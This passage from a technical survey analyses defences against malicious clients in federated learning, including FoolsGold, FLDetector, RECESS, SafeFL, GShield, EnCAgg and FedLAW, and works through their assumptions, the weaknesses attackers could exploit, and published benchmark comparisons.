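The method can fail badly if honest clients have nearly identical data. Suppose four honest clients have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and a lone attacker has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The attacker's weight is 1 and the honest clients' weights fall from 0.05 to 0, so only the attacker's updates train the model.

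Fung and colleagues found no such failure when honest clients drew their data from the same distribution, because random batches kept their updates apart. A longer history removes this protection. Let r be the squared length of the noise in an honest update divided by the squared length of the part that all honest clients share. If the shared part keeps its direction, the expected similarity of two honest clients after T rounds is roughly

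1 / (1 + r/T)

With r = 9, the similarity between two clients' summed updates is 0.1 after one round, 0.53 after ten and 0.92 after 100. Summing updates therefore exposes fake clients, but it also makes honest clients with similar data look fake.

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that comparing every pair of clients takes a lot of computation in large systems, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. A thousand clients form about 500,000 pairs. The server also has to store a history for each client.

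### Adaptive federated averaging: a running estimate of reliability

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, keep a much shorter record, which consists of how many good and bad updates each client has sent. Their method judges the updates of each round as follows:

1. The server averages the clients' models, weighted by dataset size and estimated reliability.
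2. It computes the cosine similarity of each model to this average, and the mean, median and standard deviation of these similarities.
3. If the mean is below the median, it rejects models whose similarity is more than ξ standard deviations below the median. Otherwise it rejects those more than ξ standard deviations above it.
4. It raises ξ, which starts at 2, by 0.5 and repeats the steps with the remaining models until it rejects none.

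A client with g good and b bad updates so far has an estimated reliability of

p = (3 + g) / (6 + g + b)

A new client therefore starts with a reliability of 0.5. The server models each client's reliability with a beta distribution and permanently blocks the client once the probability that its reliability is below 0.5 exceeds 95%. For a client that sends only bad updates, this probability is 94.5% after five updates and 96.7% after six. The formula therefore requires at least six bad updates to block a new client, although the paper gives the minimum as five.

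The server needs no f̂, but the median in step 2 requires an honest majority.

In the experiments, 30% of clients were malicious or faulty. With ten clients on MNIST, three of which labelled every image as a zero, the error was 3% with this method, 8% with plain averaging, 12% with the coordinate-wise median and 79% with Multi-Krum. The server blocked every client that sent random noise and nearly all those with false labels. On CIFAR-10, it blocked few of the clients with noisy images, but those clients barely affected accuracy. Muñoz-González and colleagues split the data equally among the clients, so they did not test whether the method would block honest clients with unusual data. They acknowledge that the method might miss subtler attacks.

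One such attack exploits the increase in ξ between passes. Suppose 70 honest clients have a similarity of 0.9 to the average and 30 attackers have 0.7. The standard deviation is 0.09, so the limit is 0.72 and the server rejects all the attackers. If one attacker instead sends a model pointing the opposite way, with a similarity of −1, the standard deviation rises to 0.20 and the limit falls to 0.49, so the server rejects only that client. In the next pass, ξ is 2.5 and the limit is about 0.67, so the server keeps the other 29 attackers.

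A client that makes such a sacrifice in every round is soon blocked because of its record, but the 30 attackers can avoid this by taking turns. Each then gets one bad mark and 29 good ones in 30 rounds, and its estimated reliability rises to 0.89.

Attackers can also delay or avoid being blocked by sending some good updates. After 100 good rounds, a client can send about 125 bad updates in a row before the server blocks it, and a client that alternates between good and bad updates is never blocked. The server still discards each bad update it recognises, but the history adds little to that check against these clients.

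### FLDetector: predicting the next update

An honest client with unusual data may disagree with everyone else in every round, but it does so in a consistent way. *FLDetector* (2022) therefore compares each client with its own past. The server predicts a client's next gradient from the previous one and from the change in the global model:

predicted gᵢ = previous gᵢ + H · (θ − previous θ)

Here H describes how gradients change as the model's parameters change. The server estimates a single H for all clients from recent global models and aggregated updates.

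Suppose one honest client has the loss (w − 3)²/2 and another has (w + 10)²/2. When w moves from 0 to 1, the first client's gradient changes from −3 to −2, and the second's from 10 to 11. H = 1 predicts both changes correctly, so neither client looks suspicious, although their gradients have opposite signs. If an attacker sends −3 and then 5, the prediction for the second value is −2 and the error is 7.

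The server scales the errors so that they sum to 1 in each round, and averages each client's errors over the last N rounds to get a suspicion score. It then has to decide whether there are any attackers at all, for which it uses the gap statistic:

1. For each possible number of clusters, the server measures how tightly the scores fall into that many clusters.
2. It repeats this with random scores spread evenly over the same range.
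3. It chooses the smallest number of clusters for which the real scores are clearly tighter than the random ones and another cluster would bring no clear improvement.

If the server finds only one cluster of scores, it removes nobody. If it finds more than one, it splits the scores into two groups with k-means, removes the clients in the group with the higher average score, and restarts training without them. The server can remove the larger group, so this step does not assume an honest majority. But if attackers control the aggregated updates, they can also distort the estimate of H.

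*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributes this to heterogeneous data. One reason may be that clients with different data also have different curvatures, which a single H cannot describe. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often flag honest clients, particularly when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together. Both papers propose competing methods, so the researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses.

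*Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, by Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, presents FLANDERS, which also uses forecasts. FLANDERS treats the clients' successive models as a time series and looks for anomalies. The paper claims that this works even when attackers far outnumber honest clients.

### RECESS: testing clients with altered gradients

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, have the server test clients instead of only watching them. They state that the server has no clean dataset and does not know how many clients are malicious. RECESS uses some rounds only for testing:

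1. The server takes a client's last update, scales it to length 1 and changes its direction by up to about 18 degrees.
2. It sends the result to that client as if it were the new aggregate.
3. The client applies it, trains, and returns a new update.
4. The server computes the cosine S between the test gradient and the response, and the length M of the response. The client's abnormality is −S · M if S is negative and −S/M otherwise.
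5. It subtracts a tenth of the abnormality from the client's trust score, which starts at 1. Trust can rise only after about ten good tests, and a client whose score reaches zero is excluded.

In normal rounds, the server weights each update in proportion to e raised to the client's trust score. The idea is that an honest client keeps moving towards the best model for its own data, so its response should roughly agree with its last update. Attackers who compute their updates from other clients' updates respond less consistently. If S = 0.8 and M = 2, the abnormality is −0.4 and the client passes. If S = −0.5 and M = 4, the abnormality is 2, and five such responses reduce the client's trust to zero.

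In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious and knew the honest clients' updates. The table gives accuracy in per cent without an attack and under the most damaging of five untargeted attacks. On FEMNIST, the server sampled 60 of 3,400 clients per round.

| Rule | CIFAR-10: no attack / worst attack | FEMNIST: no attack / worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 66 / 27 | 79 / 48 |
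| Trimmed mean | 66 / 23 | 82 / 57 |
| DnC | 64 / 46 | 82 / 7 |
| FLTrust, with clean data | 63 / 46 | 82 / 71 |
| RECESS | 66 / 60 | 82 / 80 |

RECESS also did better than FLDetector, especially with heterogeneous data. When 80% of each CIFAR-10 class went to one group of clients, RECESS reached 60% and 58% accuracy under two attacks, while FLDetector reached 35% and 2%. The 2% figure is well below the 10% that random guessing would give, so it may be an error.

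Attackers that behave consistently pass the test, since a client that trains on false labels follows its own data as steadily as an honest one. A backdoor attack also succeeded in every case on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It failed when Yan and colleagues replaced the weighted average with a median, but this change reintroduces the median's need for an honest majority.

Attackers can also behave honestly whenever they suspect a test. Yan and colleagues simulated attackers who guess whether a round is a test by comparing the gradient they receive with their own last update and with an estimate of the true aggregate. On FEMNIST, accuracy fell to 35% at a detection frequency of 10, compared with 80% when the attackers did not look for tests. Raising the frequency to 200 restored accuracy to 80%, but test rounds do not improve the model.

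Two colluding clients could identify test rounds by comparing the gradients they receive, since all clients receive the same gradient in a normal round but different ones in a test round. They could then pass every test and attack in every other round. The experiments do not include this attack.

The scoring formula also has a weakness, because it rewards short responses without limit. An attacker who returns the test direction at a length of 0.01 has an abnormality of −100. Once the attacker's trust is allowed to rise, a single test adds 10 to their score and multiplies their weight by about 22,000. The published formula has no upper limit on trust to prevent this.

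### How little history a large population yields

All four methods need clients to return under the same identity. Yan and colleagues drew 60 of 3,400 clients in each of 1,500 rounds, so a client took part 26 times on average, about once in 57 rounds. The table covers larger populations, assuming the server draws 60 clients at random in each of 1,500 rounds.

| Clients in the population | Average rounds per client | Share taking part at least twice | Share taking part at least six times |
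|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 | 26 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 34,000 | 2.6 | 74% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 0.4% | practically none |

With a million clients, 99.6% never return, so the server never gets a second update from them to compare with the first. Adaptive federated averaging would block nobody, because it blocks a client only after six bad updates. Even with 3,400 clients, FLDetector would often have to predict an update from one sent dozens of rounds earlier, when the model was quite different. A server could call the same clients back for several rounds in a row, but the model would then be trained on fewer people's data.

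Yan and colleagues write that real clients take part only briefly, often just once, and conclude that attackers have too few rounds to use any on honest behaviour. But a client that takes part only once also leaves no history for the server to judge, so an attacker can send a malicious update in its first round.

Attackers can also erase their records. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh note in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* that fake clients can leave and rejoin so that the server cannot link their activity. RECESS gives a new identity the full starting trust. Adaptive federated averaging gives it about half the weight of a long-trusted client, which an attacker can offset by registering twice as many clients. In FoolsGold, a new identity may have an advantage, because a single noisy update resembles others less than a long history does. Yan and colleagues exclude attacks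 with many fake clients from their threat model because they consider such attacks unrealistic.

If a server gave newcomers little or no weight until they had built up a record, it would discard most of the available data in a population of a million clients, where almost every honest client is a newcomer. Histories are more useful when a few known organisations train together. If twenty hospitals take part in all 500 rounds, for example, the server has 500 updates from each, and no hospital can easily return under another name.

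## Substitutes for clean data made from the clients or the training run

A server can build a test for new updates from the sequence of its own global models, which it has in full even if it rarely sees the same client twice. Other methods rely on a few clients that the operator trusts, or on tests that clients run on their own data. None of these methods requires the operator to collect clean data, but for each one the operator needs some reason to believe that the reference is sound.

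### SafeFL: synthetic data from the first rounds

In SafeFL, the defence proposed in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, the server invents a small dataset and tests every client's model on it. The invented data need not resemble the clients' data. They only have to give malicious models a higher loss than honest ones, whereas FLTrust's clean data also have to supply a usable update. The server proceeds as follows:

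1. In each of the first 25 or 30 rounds, it sorts the clients' models into clusters with k-means, averages the largest cluster and records the resulting global model.
2. It creates 100 synthetic examples with labels.
3. It picks one of the recorded models at random and trains it on these examples for 15 steps.
4. It compares the result with the model it recorded 15 rounds later, and adjusts the examples and labels by gradient descent to bring the two closer together.
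5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 between 5,000 and 10,000 times, and then keeps the dataset for the rest of training.
6. In every later round, it computes the loss of each client's model on the dataset and rejects clients with high losses.

Suppose the model has one parameter w, the loss on an example x is (w − x)²/2, and the step size is ½. One training step from w = 0 then gives w = x/2. If the recorded model moved from 0 to 1 in one step, the example x = 2 reproduces that move. Later, honest clients return models of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3, which have losses of 0.02, 0 and 0.045 on this example. A malicious model of −2 has a loss of 8, so the server rejects it.

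The server records 25 models and pairs those that are 15 rounds apart, so it has only ten pairs to reproduce. The dataset therefore reflects a short stretch of early training, while full runs lasted 1,000 to 2,000 rounds. In the tests it was still useful at round 750, when malicious models had much higher losses on it than honest ones.

### Two ways to judge the losses

The first variant, SafeFL-ML, rejects every client whose loss is above the median. It weights the others by 1 divided by their loss, so that better-fitting models count more. The server doesn't need to estimate the number of malicious clients, but it always rejects about half of the clients. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, it rejects at least 20 honest ones.

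That puts a ceiling on how many clients the rule can classify correctly. With a malicious share p of up to one half, the highest possible accuracy is ½ + p. The accuracies reported for CIFAR-10 under the Trim attack are all above this ceiling:

| Malicious clients | Highest possible detection accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 60% | 94% |
| 20% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% | 80% | 90% |
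| 40% | 90% | 97% |

The experiments must therefore have used a different rule or a different way of counting. The printed formula for the weights is also wrong, because it divides by the sum over all clients, including the rejected ones. If four clients have losses of 0.30, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.38, the server keeps the first two, whose weights add to only 0.54. The global model's parameters would then shrink by almost half in a single round. The code used in the experiments presumably rescales the weights.

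The second variant, SafeFL-CL, groups the losses with Mean-Shift, the algorithm that SignGuard uses, and averages the models in the largest cluster. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and no attack, it accepted every client and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 82% for SafeFL-ML and 85% for plain averaging. With 30% malicious clients, its accuracy was at least 79% under all six attacks in the main tests, and backdoors succeeded in at most 5% of cases. Even with strongly heterogeneous data, where each client had only three of the ten classes, it classified between 92% and 99% of clients correctly.

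Like SignGuard, SafeFL-CL relies on honest clients forming the largest cluster. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* reports tests with up to 40% malicious clients and dismisses higher shares as impractical, arguing that an attacker could hardly control so many real participants. That argument is weaker if the attacker can register fake clients.

Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the test. The server sends its global models to the clients, so a malicious client can record the same sequence and synthesise a similar dataset. It could then train a model that has a low loss on this dataset but fails on real data. SafeFL-ML would give such a model more weight, since a model with a loss of 0.003 gets 100 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.3.

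### When the reference comes from the attackers

The quality of SafeFL's dataset depends on the filtering in the first rounds. In the example with one parameter, if attackers had moved the recorded model from 0 to −1 instead of 1, the server would have synthesised x = −2. The malicious model of −2 would then have a loss of zero and the honest models would have losses of 7.2 to 9.2, so the server would reject the honest clients for the rest of training.

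A minority of attackers may be able to arrange this. If the early filter forms two clusters with k-means, one attacker can send an enormous model that gets a cluster to itself, as with other defences that keep the larger cluster. The server then keeps the other cluster, so the remaining attackers help determine the recorded global models. Attackers who do this for 25 rounds can influence the server's test for the next thousand.

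The results of *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* confirm that the later test depends heavily on the first filter. When Mean-Shift replaced k-means in the early rounds, with everything else unchanged, detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95–100% to 72–83%. Accepting every client would have scored 70%, because 70% of the clients were honest, so the later test added little.

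Better filtering cannot stop a malicious majority, because the attackers can still imitate an honest majority by training on invented data. The server computes a synthetic dataset from the clients' messages, so the dataset adds no information about who is honest. The same is true of any other reference computed only from those messages. To withstand a malicious majority, the server has to know something else, such as which clients are honest or during which period all of them are.

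### GShield: assuming that the first rounds are safe

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, use knowledge about time. They describe GShield as a defence that needs no prior knowledge of adversaries, no clean auxiliary data and no assumptions about how client data are distributed. But training begins with a "Safe Round" phase in which the server assumes that there are no malicious clients. During this phase, GShield learns what honest updates look like:

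1. The server collects the gradients of the clients taking part and clusters them by cosine similarity.
2. It treats the largest dense cluster as typical honest behaviour, which leaves out honest clients with poor or unusual data.
3. It records the mean and variance of the similarity scores in this cluster, and combines them over several rounds into a normal distribution.
4. In later rounds, it computes the same kind of score for each new update and excludes updates that deviate significantly from this distribution.

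The server therefore learns from ordinary clients in the first rounds and assumes, without independent evidence, that they all behave honestly. This assumption is stronger than SafeFL's, which allows for a malicious minority in the early rounds. Malicious clients can be present as long as they train as instructed during this phase, because their updates are then correct examples of honest behaviour. However, an attacker who knows about the phase would attack straight away.

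The pseudocode for GShield does not enforce the assumption. In it, the compromised clients flip their labels from the first round, including during the safe phase.

Sameera and colleagues designed GShield to defend against attacks that flip labels from one class to another. They report that removing malicious and low-quality clients improved accuracy on the targeted class by 43% to 65%. They compared GShield with FLAME, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean on tabular and image data.

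A baseline from the first rounds can also become outdated. Suppose two honest clients have losses that are lowest at w = 3 and w = 4. At the start of training, when w = 0, their gradients point the same way, with a cosine of 1. At w = 3.5, which minimizes the average of the two losses, the gradients point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. A server that used the early agreement as its baseline would now treat both clients as suspicious. SafeFL avoids this problem because it tests losses instead of agreement between gradients, although its dataset also stays fixed.

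### EnCAgg: a few clients known to be honest

Zhang and colleagues' method, EnCAgg, does not require the share of malicious clients to be known, and they say it does not require access to trusted data. But it assumes that at least two clients, and at most half of the honest ones, are known to the server to be "strictly benign". These clients compute their updates from clean data, so the operator relies on clean data without having a copy of it. The operator could use the average of these updates as the reference in FLTrust.

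EnCAgg uses the known clients mainly to decide how close two honest updates should be. In each round, the server takes the following steps:

1. It finds the two directions in which the updates vary most, and describes each update by its position along these two directions. This gives one point per client on a flat map.
2. It measures the distances between all pairs of known honest clients on the map, sorts them, and takes the distance 20% of the way up the list as the radius.
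3. It runs DBSCAN, the algorithm that MUDGUARD uses, with this radius. The result is a number of clusters and some isolated points.
4. It selects the cluster that contains the two clients whose distance set the radius, or the nearest cluster if these two are isolated. From that cluster, it keeps only updates within three radii of a known honest client. It also keeps the isolated points for now.
5. It draws a new map of the remaining updates, and a small neural network adds artificial points near the edge of the honest cluster.
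6. It runs DBSCAN again and averages the full updates of the clients now in the honest cluster. The artificial points do not enter the average.

The artificial points let DBSCAN link outlying updates to the cluster. Suppose the radius is 1 and the update from an honest client with unusual data lies 1.8 from the edge of the cluster. DBSCAN does not connect them directly, but can connect them through an artificial point halfway between if that point has enough neighbours. This step does not distinguish an honest outlier from a malicious one at the same distance. The limit of three radii, which the server applies again after the second clustering, prevents attackers from forming a long chain away from the honest updates.

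On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, Zhang and colleagues measured 81.6% accuracy for EnCAgg without an attack. Under three attacks, its lowest accuracy was 80.6% with up to 10% malicious clients and 80.4% with up to 60%. FLTrust, which had clean data, fell to 19% with up to 60% malicious clients. On MIND, a collection of news-reading records, EnCAgg's score for recommending articles fell only from 65.2 to 62.3 with up to 80% malicious clients, where 50 is no better than chance.

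These results show that trusted clients can replace an honest majority, but they do not show how useful the other clients are. When 12 of the 20 clients were malicious, the server could identify two to four of the eight honest ones. It could have averaged only the updates from those known clients, which no attack could have affected, but the comparison does not include this rule. The artificial points added little in the test that measured their effect. Leaving them out lowered the scores on MIND by about 0.1 points, while leaving out the map lowered them by about 0.7.

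### What the flat map hides

The server selects updates by their position on the map but averages them in full, so attackers can try to hide changes in directions the map does not show. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the honest updates and the server's rule, stays close to the honest cluster on the map, and deviates in the hidden directions. With up to 60% malicious clients, accuracy was 94.7%, apparently on MNIST, where it was about 98% under the other attacks. The next best rule reached 76.1%.

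If many attackers deviate in the same hidden direction, the updates vary more in that direction, and it may become one of the map's two axes. This limits the attack, but as with DnC, differences between groups of honest clients can determine the axes instead.

The paper gives a bound for the deviation. If an update lies within three radii of an honest one on the map, the squared distance between the full updates is at most

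9ε² + 2(n − 1)(d − 2)λ₂

where ε is the radius, d the number of parameters and λ₂ the variance in the second direction on the map. Because d can be in the millions, this allows an enormous deviation. A tighter bound follows from the fact that n updates can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so d − 2 can be replaced by n − 3. With 20 clients, the second term is then 646λ₂, which is still large.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training can converge for any share of malicious clients if the radius satisfies a certain inequality. When malicious updates get through the filter, that inequality requires the sum of the accepted honest gradients to be large enough. Near the best model, the gradients of heterogeneous clients largely cancel out, so this requirement isn't met. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that the server reaches the best model when some malicious updates get through.

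The defense can also fail if one of the known clients is malicious. If there are only two, the distance between them is always the radius, so an attacker who takes over one can make the radius large enough to admit every other attacker. The known clients must take part in every round and represent the variety of honest data. If they are all company employees with similar phones, the radius will be small, and the server may reject honest users whose data differ.

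### Letting clients test the models

An operator who does not know which clients are honest can ask many clients to test models on their own data. BaFFLe (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) defends against backdoors by having a group of clients compare the new global model's errors in each class with those of earlier models that the server accepted. The clients vote on whether the new model looks poisoned, and the server discards it if enough of them object. FLShield (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) instead uses clients' data to validate local models before the server combines them.

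Voting limits false reports because a malicious validator has only one vote, however strongly it objects. But the server has to decide how many objections are enough. Let v be the number of validators, m the number of malicious ones, and q the number of objections at which the server rejects a model. Two conditions follow:

- Attackers must not be able to reject a good model on their own, so q must be greater than m.
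- Honest validators must be able to reject a bad model when every attacker approves it, so q must be at most the number of honest validators who notice the harm.

If all v − m honest validators notice, a suitable q exists only when m is less than v/2. With ten validators, three of them malicious, any q from 4 to 7 works. A backdoor can narrow this range because it affects only certain inputs, and validators without such inputs cannot detect it. If four of the seven honest validators have relevant data, q must be exactly 4. If only three do, no value of q works, even though most validators are honest.

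The server therefore still has to assume a number of attackers, because it must set a limit on malicious votes without knowing m. If the server draws the validators at random, m also changes from round to round, as f does when the server draws clients to train.

The consequences of a wrong limit depend on what the clients vote on. When they accept or reject the whole global model, attackers with q votes can stop training by rejecting every round's model. When they judge local models separately, the same attackers could exclude honest clients of their choice while training continues. In LiD-FL, where clients vote for the best model on a list, a bad result in one round replaces only one entry.

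### Learning the weights from reported losses

Clients can also report their losses as numbers. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, present such a method, FedLAW, which they published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The server looks for the model θ and the client weights wᵢ that together minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ · fᵢ(θ)

where fᵢ is client i's loss. The weights add up to 1. No weight may exceed a limit t, and at most s clients may have a weight above zero. Each round requires two exchanges with the clients:

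1. The server sends θ, and each client returns its gradient gᵢ.
2. The server computes a trial model with the weights from the previous round and sends it to the clients.
3. Each client returns its loss on the trial model, fᵢ, and its gradient there.
4. The server averages these second gradients with the old weights to get a reference gradient g̃. It gives each client the score hᵢ = wᵢ + αβ · ⟨gᵢ, g̃⟩ − β · fᵢ, where α and β are step sizes.
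5. It keeps the s clients with the highest scores and sets all other weights to zero. It then chooses the permitted weights closest to the remaining scores, and uses them to update θ.

A client gains weight if its gradient agrees with the reference and its loss on the trial model is low. The inner product is similar to the trust score in FLTrust, but here the reference comes from the clients that already have weight. If attackers have much of the weight, they also determine much of the reference.

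An attacker can gain only a limited amount by reporting false losses. The server can reject negative values, so the attacker's best option is to report zero. When the model guesses at random among ten classes, honest losses are about 2.3, and the attacker gains 2.3β over an honest client. Once honest losses have fallen to 0.1, the gain is 0.1β per round. Limiting the length of gradients limits the attacker's gain from the inner product, and t limits its weight regardless of its score.

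These limits do not work without a bound on the number of attackers. If s is larger than the number of honest clients, some attackers can keep a positive weight even when every honest client scores higher. The natural choice sets s to n − f̂ and t to 1/(n − f̂), which leaves out f̂ clients and gives all others the same weight. A larger t lets the server weight the remaining clients unequally, but also gives more influence to any attacker among them. With 200 clients and f̂ = 80, the natural choice gives 120 clients a weight of 1/120 each. If all 80 attackers got into this group, they would hold two thirds of the total weight.

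Parsa and colleagues' main robustness theorem also requires 2f + 2 ≤ n and assumes that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one. They treat false losses in a separate theorem. The resulting error bound is weak when there are many attackers. If H is the typical distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean, the bound for 80 attackers among 200 clients is at least 32H. A server that followed one honest client chosen at random would typically be only H from the honest mean.

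FedLAW did much better in tests than this bound suggests. Parsa and colleagues tested it with 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with moderate heterogeneity and 40% of clients flipping labels, it reached 70.5% accuracy. The next best rule, Bulyan, which refines a selection made by Krum, reached 62.2%. With strong heterogeneity and attackers who reversed their gradients, FedLAW led by 59.4% to 56.2%. It can give more weight to honest clients with rare classes, which may explain part of the advantage.

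The weights usually settled within the first 20 rounds. The convergence proof requires β to shrink towards zero, so the weights respond more and more slowly to new evidence. A client that behaves honestly until the weights settle may therefore keep its weight for many rounds after turning malicious. Parsa and colleagues have in mind long-term participants such as hospitals and banks, which are less likely to change in this way than anonymous devices.

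### Where each reference gets its trust

| Method | Reference | Why the server trusts it | How attackers could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeFL | data that reproduce the first 25 or 30 global models | honest clients form the largest cluster in the early rounds | poison those rounds |
| GShield | usual similarity of updates in the first rounds | nobody attacks in those rounds | attack from the start |
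| EnCAgg | updates from at least two named clients | the operator knows that they are honest | take over a named client |
| BaFFLe, FLShield | tests on clients' own data | honest validators who notice the harm outnumber malicious ones | win enough votes |
| FedLAW | reported losses and gradients on a trial model | at most a known number of clients, fewer than half, are malicious | report low losses and gain weight before attacking |

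The choice of substitute depends on what the operator can control. Early rounds are a good source of trust if the operator decides who takes part in them, but not if anyone can join on the first day. Relying on named clients works however many fake clients join, but the operator has to protect the named ones throughout training. Relying on a majority of validators requires neither a safe start nor protected clients, but an attacker can create a malicious majority by registering enough fake clients.

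An operator could combine the first two sources by running SafeFL's first 25 rounds with only invited devices and then opening registration. The early filter would have few or no attackers to remove, and the invited devices could leave once the server had its dataset. SafeFL-CL would still need honest clients to form the largest cluster of losses in each later round. A fixed limit on the loss, set from the invited devices' models, would remove that requirement, but the losses of honest users whose data differ from the invited devices' data might exceed the limit.

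## How the defences compare when tested

An operator choosing between these defences first needs to know which ones the server can run. The table lists what each defence requires and how it behaves when every client is honest.

| Defence | Needs clean data | Needs a number of malicious clients | Other knowledge or settings | Assumes an honest majority | With no attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
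| Coordinate-wise median | no | no | none | yes | ignores minorities |
| Geometric median | no | no | none | yes | gives minorities too little weight |
| Trimmed mean | no | yes | none | yes | drops 2f̂ honest values per coordinate |
| Multi-Krum | no | yes | none | yes | drops at least f̂ honest updates |
| DnC | no | yes | none | yes | drops honest updates in proportion to f̂ |
| Centred clipping | no | only for the best radius | clipping radius | yes | close to the mean if the radius is large |
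| FoundationFL with median | no | no | number of copies | yes | close to the mean in tests |
| FLAME | no | no | amount of noise | yes | can keep all updates, but adds noise |
| SignGuard | no | no | honest clients form the largest cluster | yes | can keep all updates |
| Bayesian aggregation | no | no | scale of the updates | yes | matched the mean in tests |
| SafeFL-CL | no | no | a reliable filter in the first rounds | yes | can keep all updates |
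| FoolsGold | no | no | honest clients' data differ | no | fails if honest clients look alike |
| FLDetector | no | no | clients return under the same identity | no | can keep all clients |
| LiD-FL | no | upper limit | clients test the models | no | only one client trains per round |
| EnCAgg | no | no | at least two clients known to be honest | no | close to the mean in tests |
| FLTrust | yes | no | clean data resemble the clients' data | no | close to the mean if the data match |
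| Zeno | yes | yes | none | no | drops f̂ honest updates |

Every defence with "no" in the first two columns depends on something in the next two. Only experiments that test all the defences against the same attacks can show how much accuracy the extra knowledge adds. Most of these experiments come from papers that propose a defence or an attack, so the researchers usually have a stake in the result.

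### Ten rules against eight attacks

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) compared ten aggregation rules under eight attacks in *XFED*. They were proposing an attack, so they had no defence to promote, but they did have a reason to show that defences fail.

The table covers nine of the rules, tested with 20% malicious clients and all clients taking part in every round. There were 100 clients for MNIST, 50 for CIFAR-10, 100 for Purchase and 30 for HAR. In Purchase, the model sorts shoppers into 100 groups by what they bought. In HAR, it recognises activities such as walking from phone motion sensors, and each client holds one real person's data. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent without an attack, then under the worst attack.

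| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase | HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 95 / 10 | 87 / 10 | 75 / 0 | 97 / 7 |
| Median | 95 / 80 | 82 / 44 | 72 / 35 | 94 / 82 |
| Trimmed mean | 95 / 73 | 80 / 28 | 74 / 30 | 97 / 81 |
| Multi-Krum | 95 / 82 | 82 / 59 | 75 / 57 | 96 / 84 |
| Clipped-Clustering | 94 / 14 | 81 / 18 | 75 / 6 | 97 / 53 |
| SignGuard | 95 / 14 | 84 / 55 | 74 / 6 | 97 / 53 |
| FoolsGold | 95 / 59 | 85 / 32 | 74 / 18 | 97 / 90 |
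| FLAME | 93 / 14 | 84 / 17 | 74 / 21 | 95 / 39 |
| FLTrust | 95 / 87 | 80 / 71 | 74 / 65 | 96 / 86 |

Clipped-Clustering shortens long updates, splits the updates into two clusters and averages the larger one. One of the eight attacks has versions only for the first four rules, so the test was slightly easier for the other five.

FLTrust, which had 100 clean examples, did best under attack on three of the four datasets. It lost at most about 12 percentage points in any of the nine settings that Mouri and colleagues tried, and they call it the most consistent defence with up to 30% malicious clients. It may not work far above 30%, since it failed in the EnCAgg experiments with up to 60% malicious clients.

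Multi-Krum, which needs to know the number of malicious clients but doesn't need clean data, finished 2 to 12 points behind FLTrust. A server with neither that number nor clean data could have come within 7 points of FLTrust on MNIST by using the median, and could have beaten it on HAR with FoolsGold. On Purchase, its best choice was the median, which finished 30 points behind FLTrust. The server would also have had to pick the right rule in advance, because FoolsGold lost 56 points on Purchase. HAR suits FoolsGold because it was the only one of the four datasets on which clients' data differed.

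If no clean data exist, Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum when fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. But Multi-Krum needs f̂. They describe the server as assuming that at most c clients are malicious, but don't say how an operator would find c. The advice helps an operator who has independent reason to believe that the share is below 20%. With 100 clients, that operator could set f̂ to 19 and accept the drawbacks of overestimating when fewer clients are malicious.

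### When imperfect clean data are worse than none

FLTrust's clean examples came from the training data, the best match an operator could hope for. Mouri and colleagues also tested worse matches on Purchase by taking more of the examples from a single class. The table compares the results with those of Multi-Krum under the same attack, again with 20% malicious clients.

| Rule | Share of clean data from one class | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
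|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 10% | 73.9 | 65.1 |
| FLTrust | 30% | 71.5 | 61.6 |
| FLTrust | 50% | 68.5 | 58.3 |
| FLTrust | 70% | 61.9 | 47.1 |
| FLTrust | 90% | 60.2 | 43.1 |
| Multi-Krum | none needed | 74.5 | 57.1 |

At 50%, FLTrust is barely ahead of Multi-Krum under attack and six points behind without an attack. At 70%, it is behind in both cases. An operator who doubts that the clean data resemble the clients' data may therefore do better using Multi-Krum with a cautious guess at f̂.

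Random client selection can weaken Multi-Krum in particular. In a second Purchase test, the server drew 100 of 10,000 clients at random each round, and Multi-Krum's worst loss rose from 18 to 45 points, possibly because the number of malicious clients varied between rounds. FLTrust lost at most 7 points. If 20% of the population is malicious, a draw of 100 contains more than 20 malicious clients in about 44% of rounds, so an f̂ of 20 would often be too low. The malicious share varies less in larger draws. In a test on handwritten characters with 500 of 50,000 clients per round, Multi-Krum's worst loss was 23 points, about the same as with a fixed group of 200.

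Some of these figures should be read with caution because they may contain copying errors. All ten no-attack accuracies in the test with 10,000 clients are exactly 0.25 points higher than those with 100 clients, which is very unlikely to happen in separate training runs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the losses of plain averaging, the median and Multi-Krum under three attacks are identical to the last digit for two networks.

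### Whether plain averaging is enough

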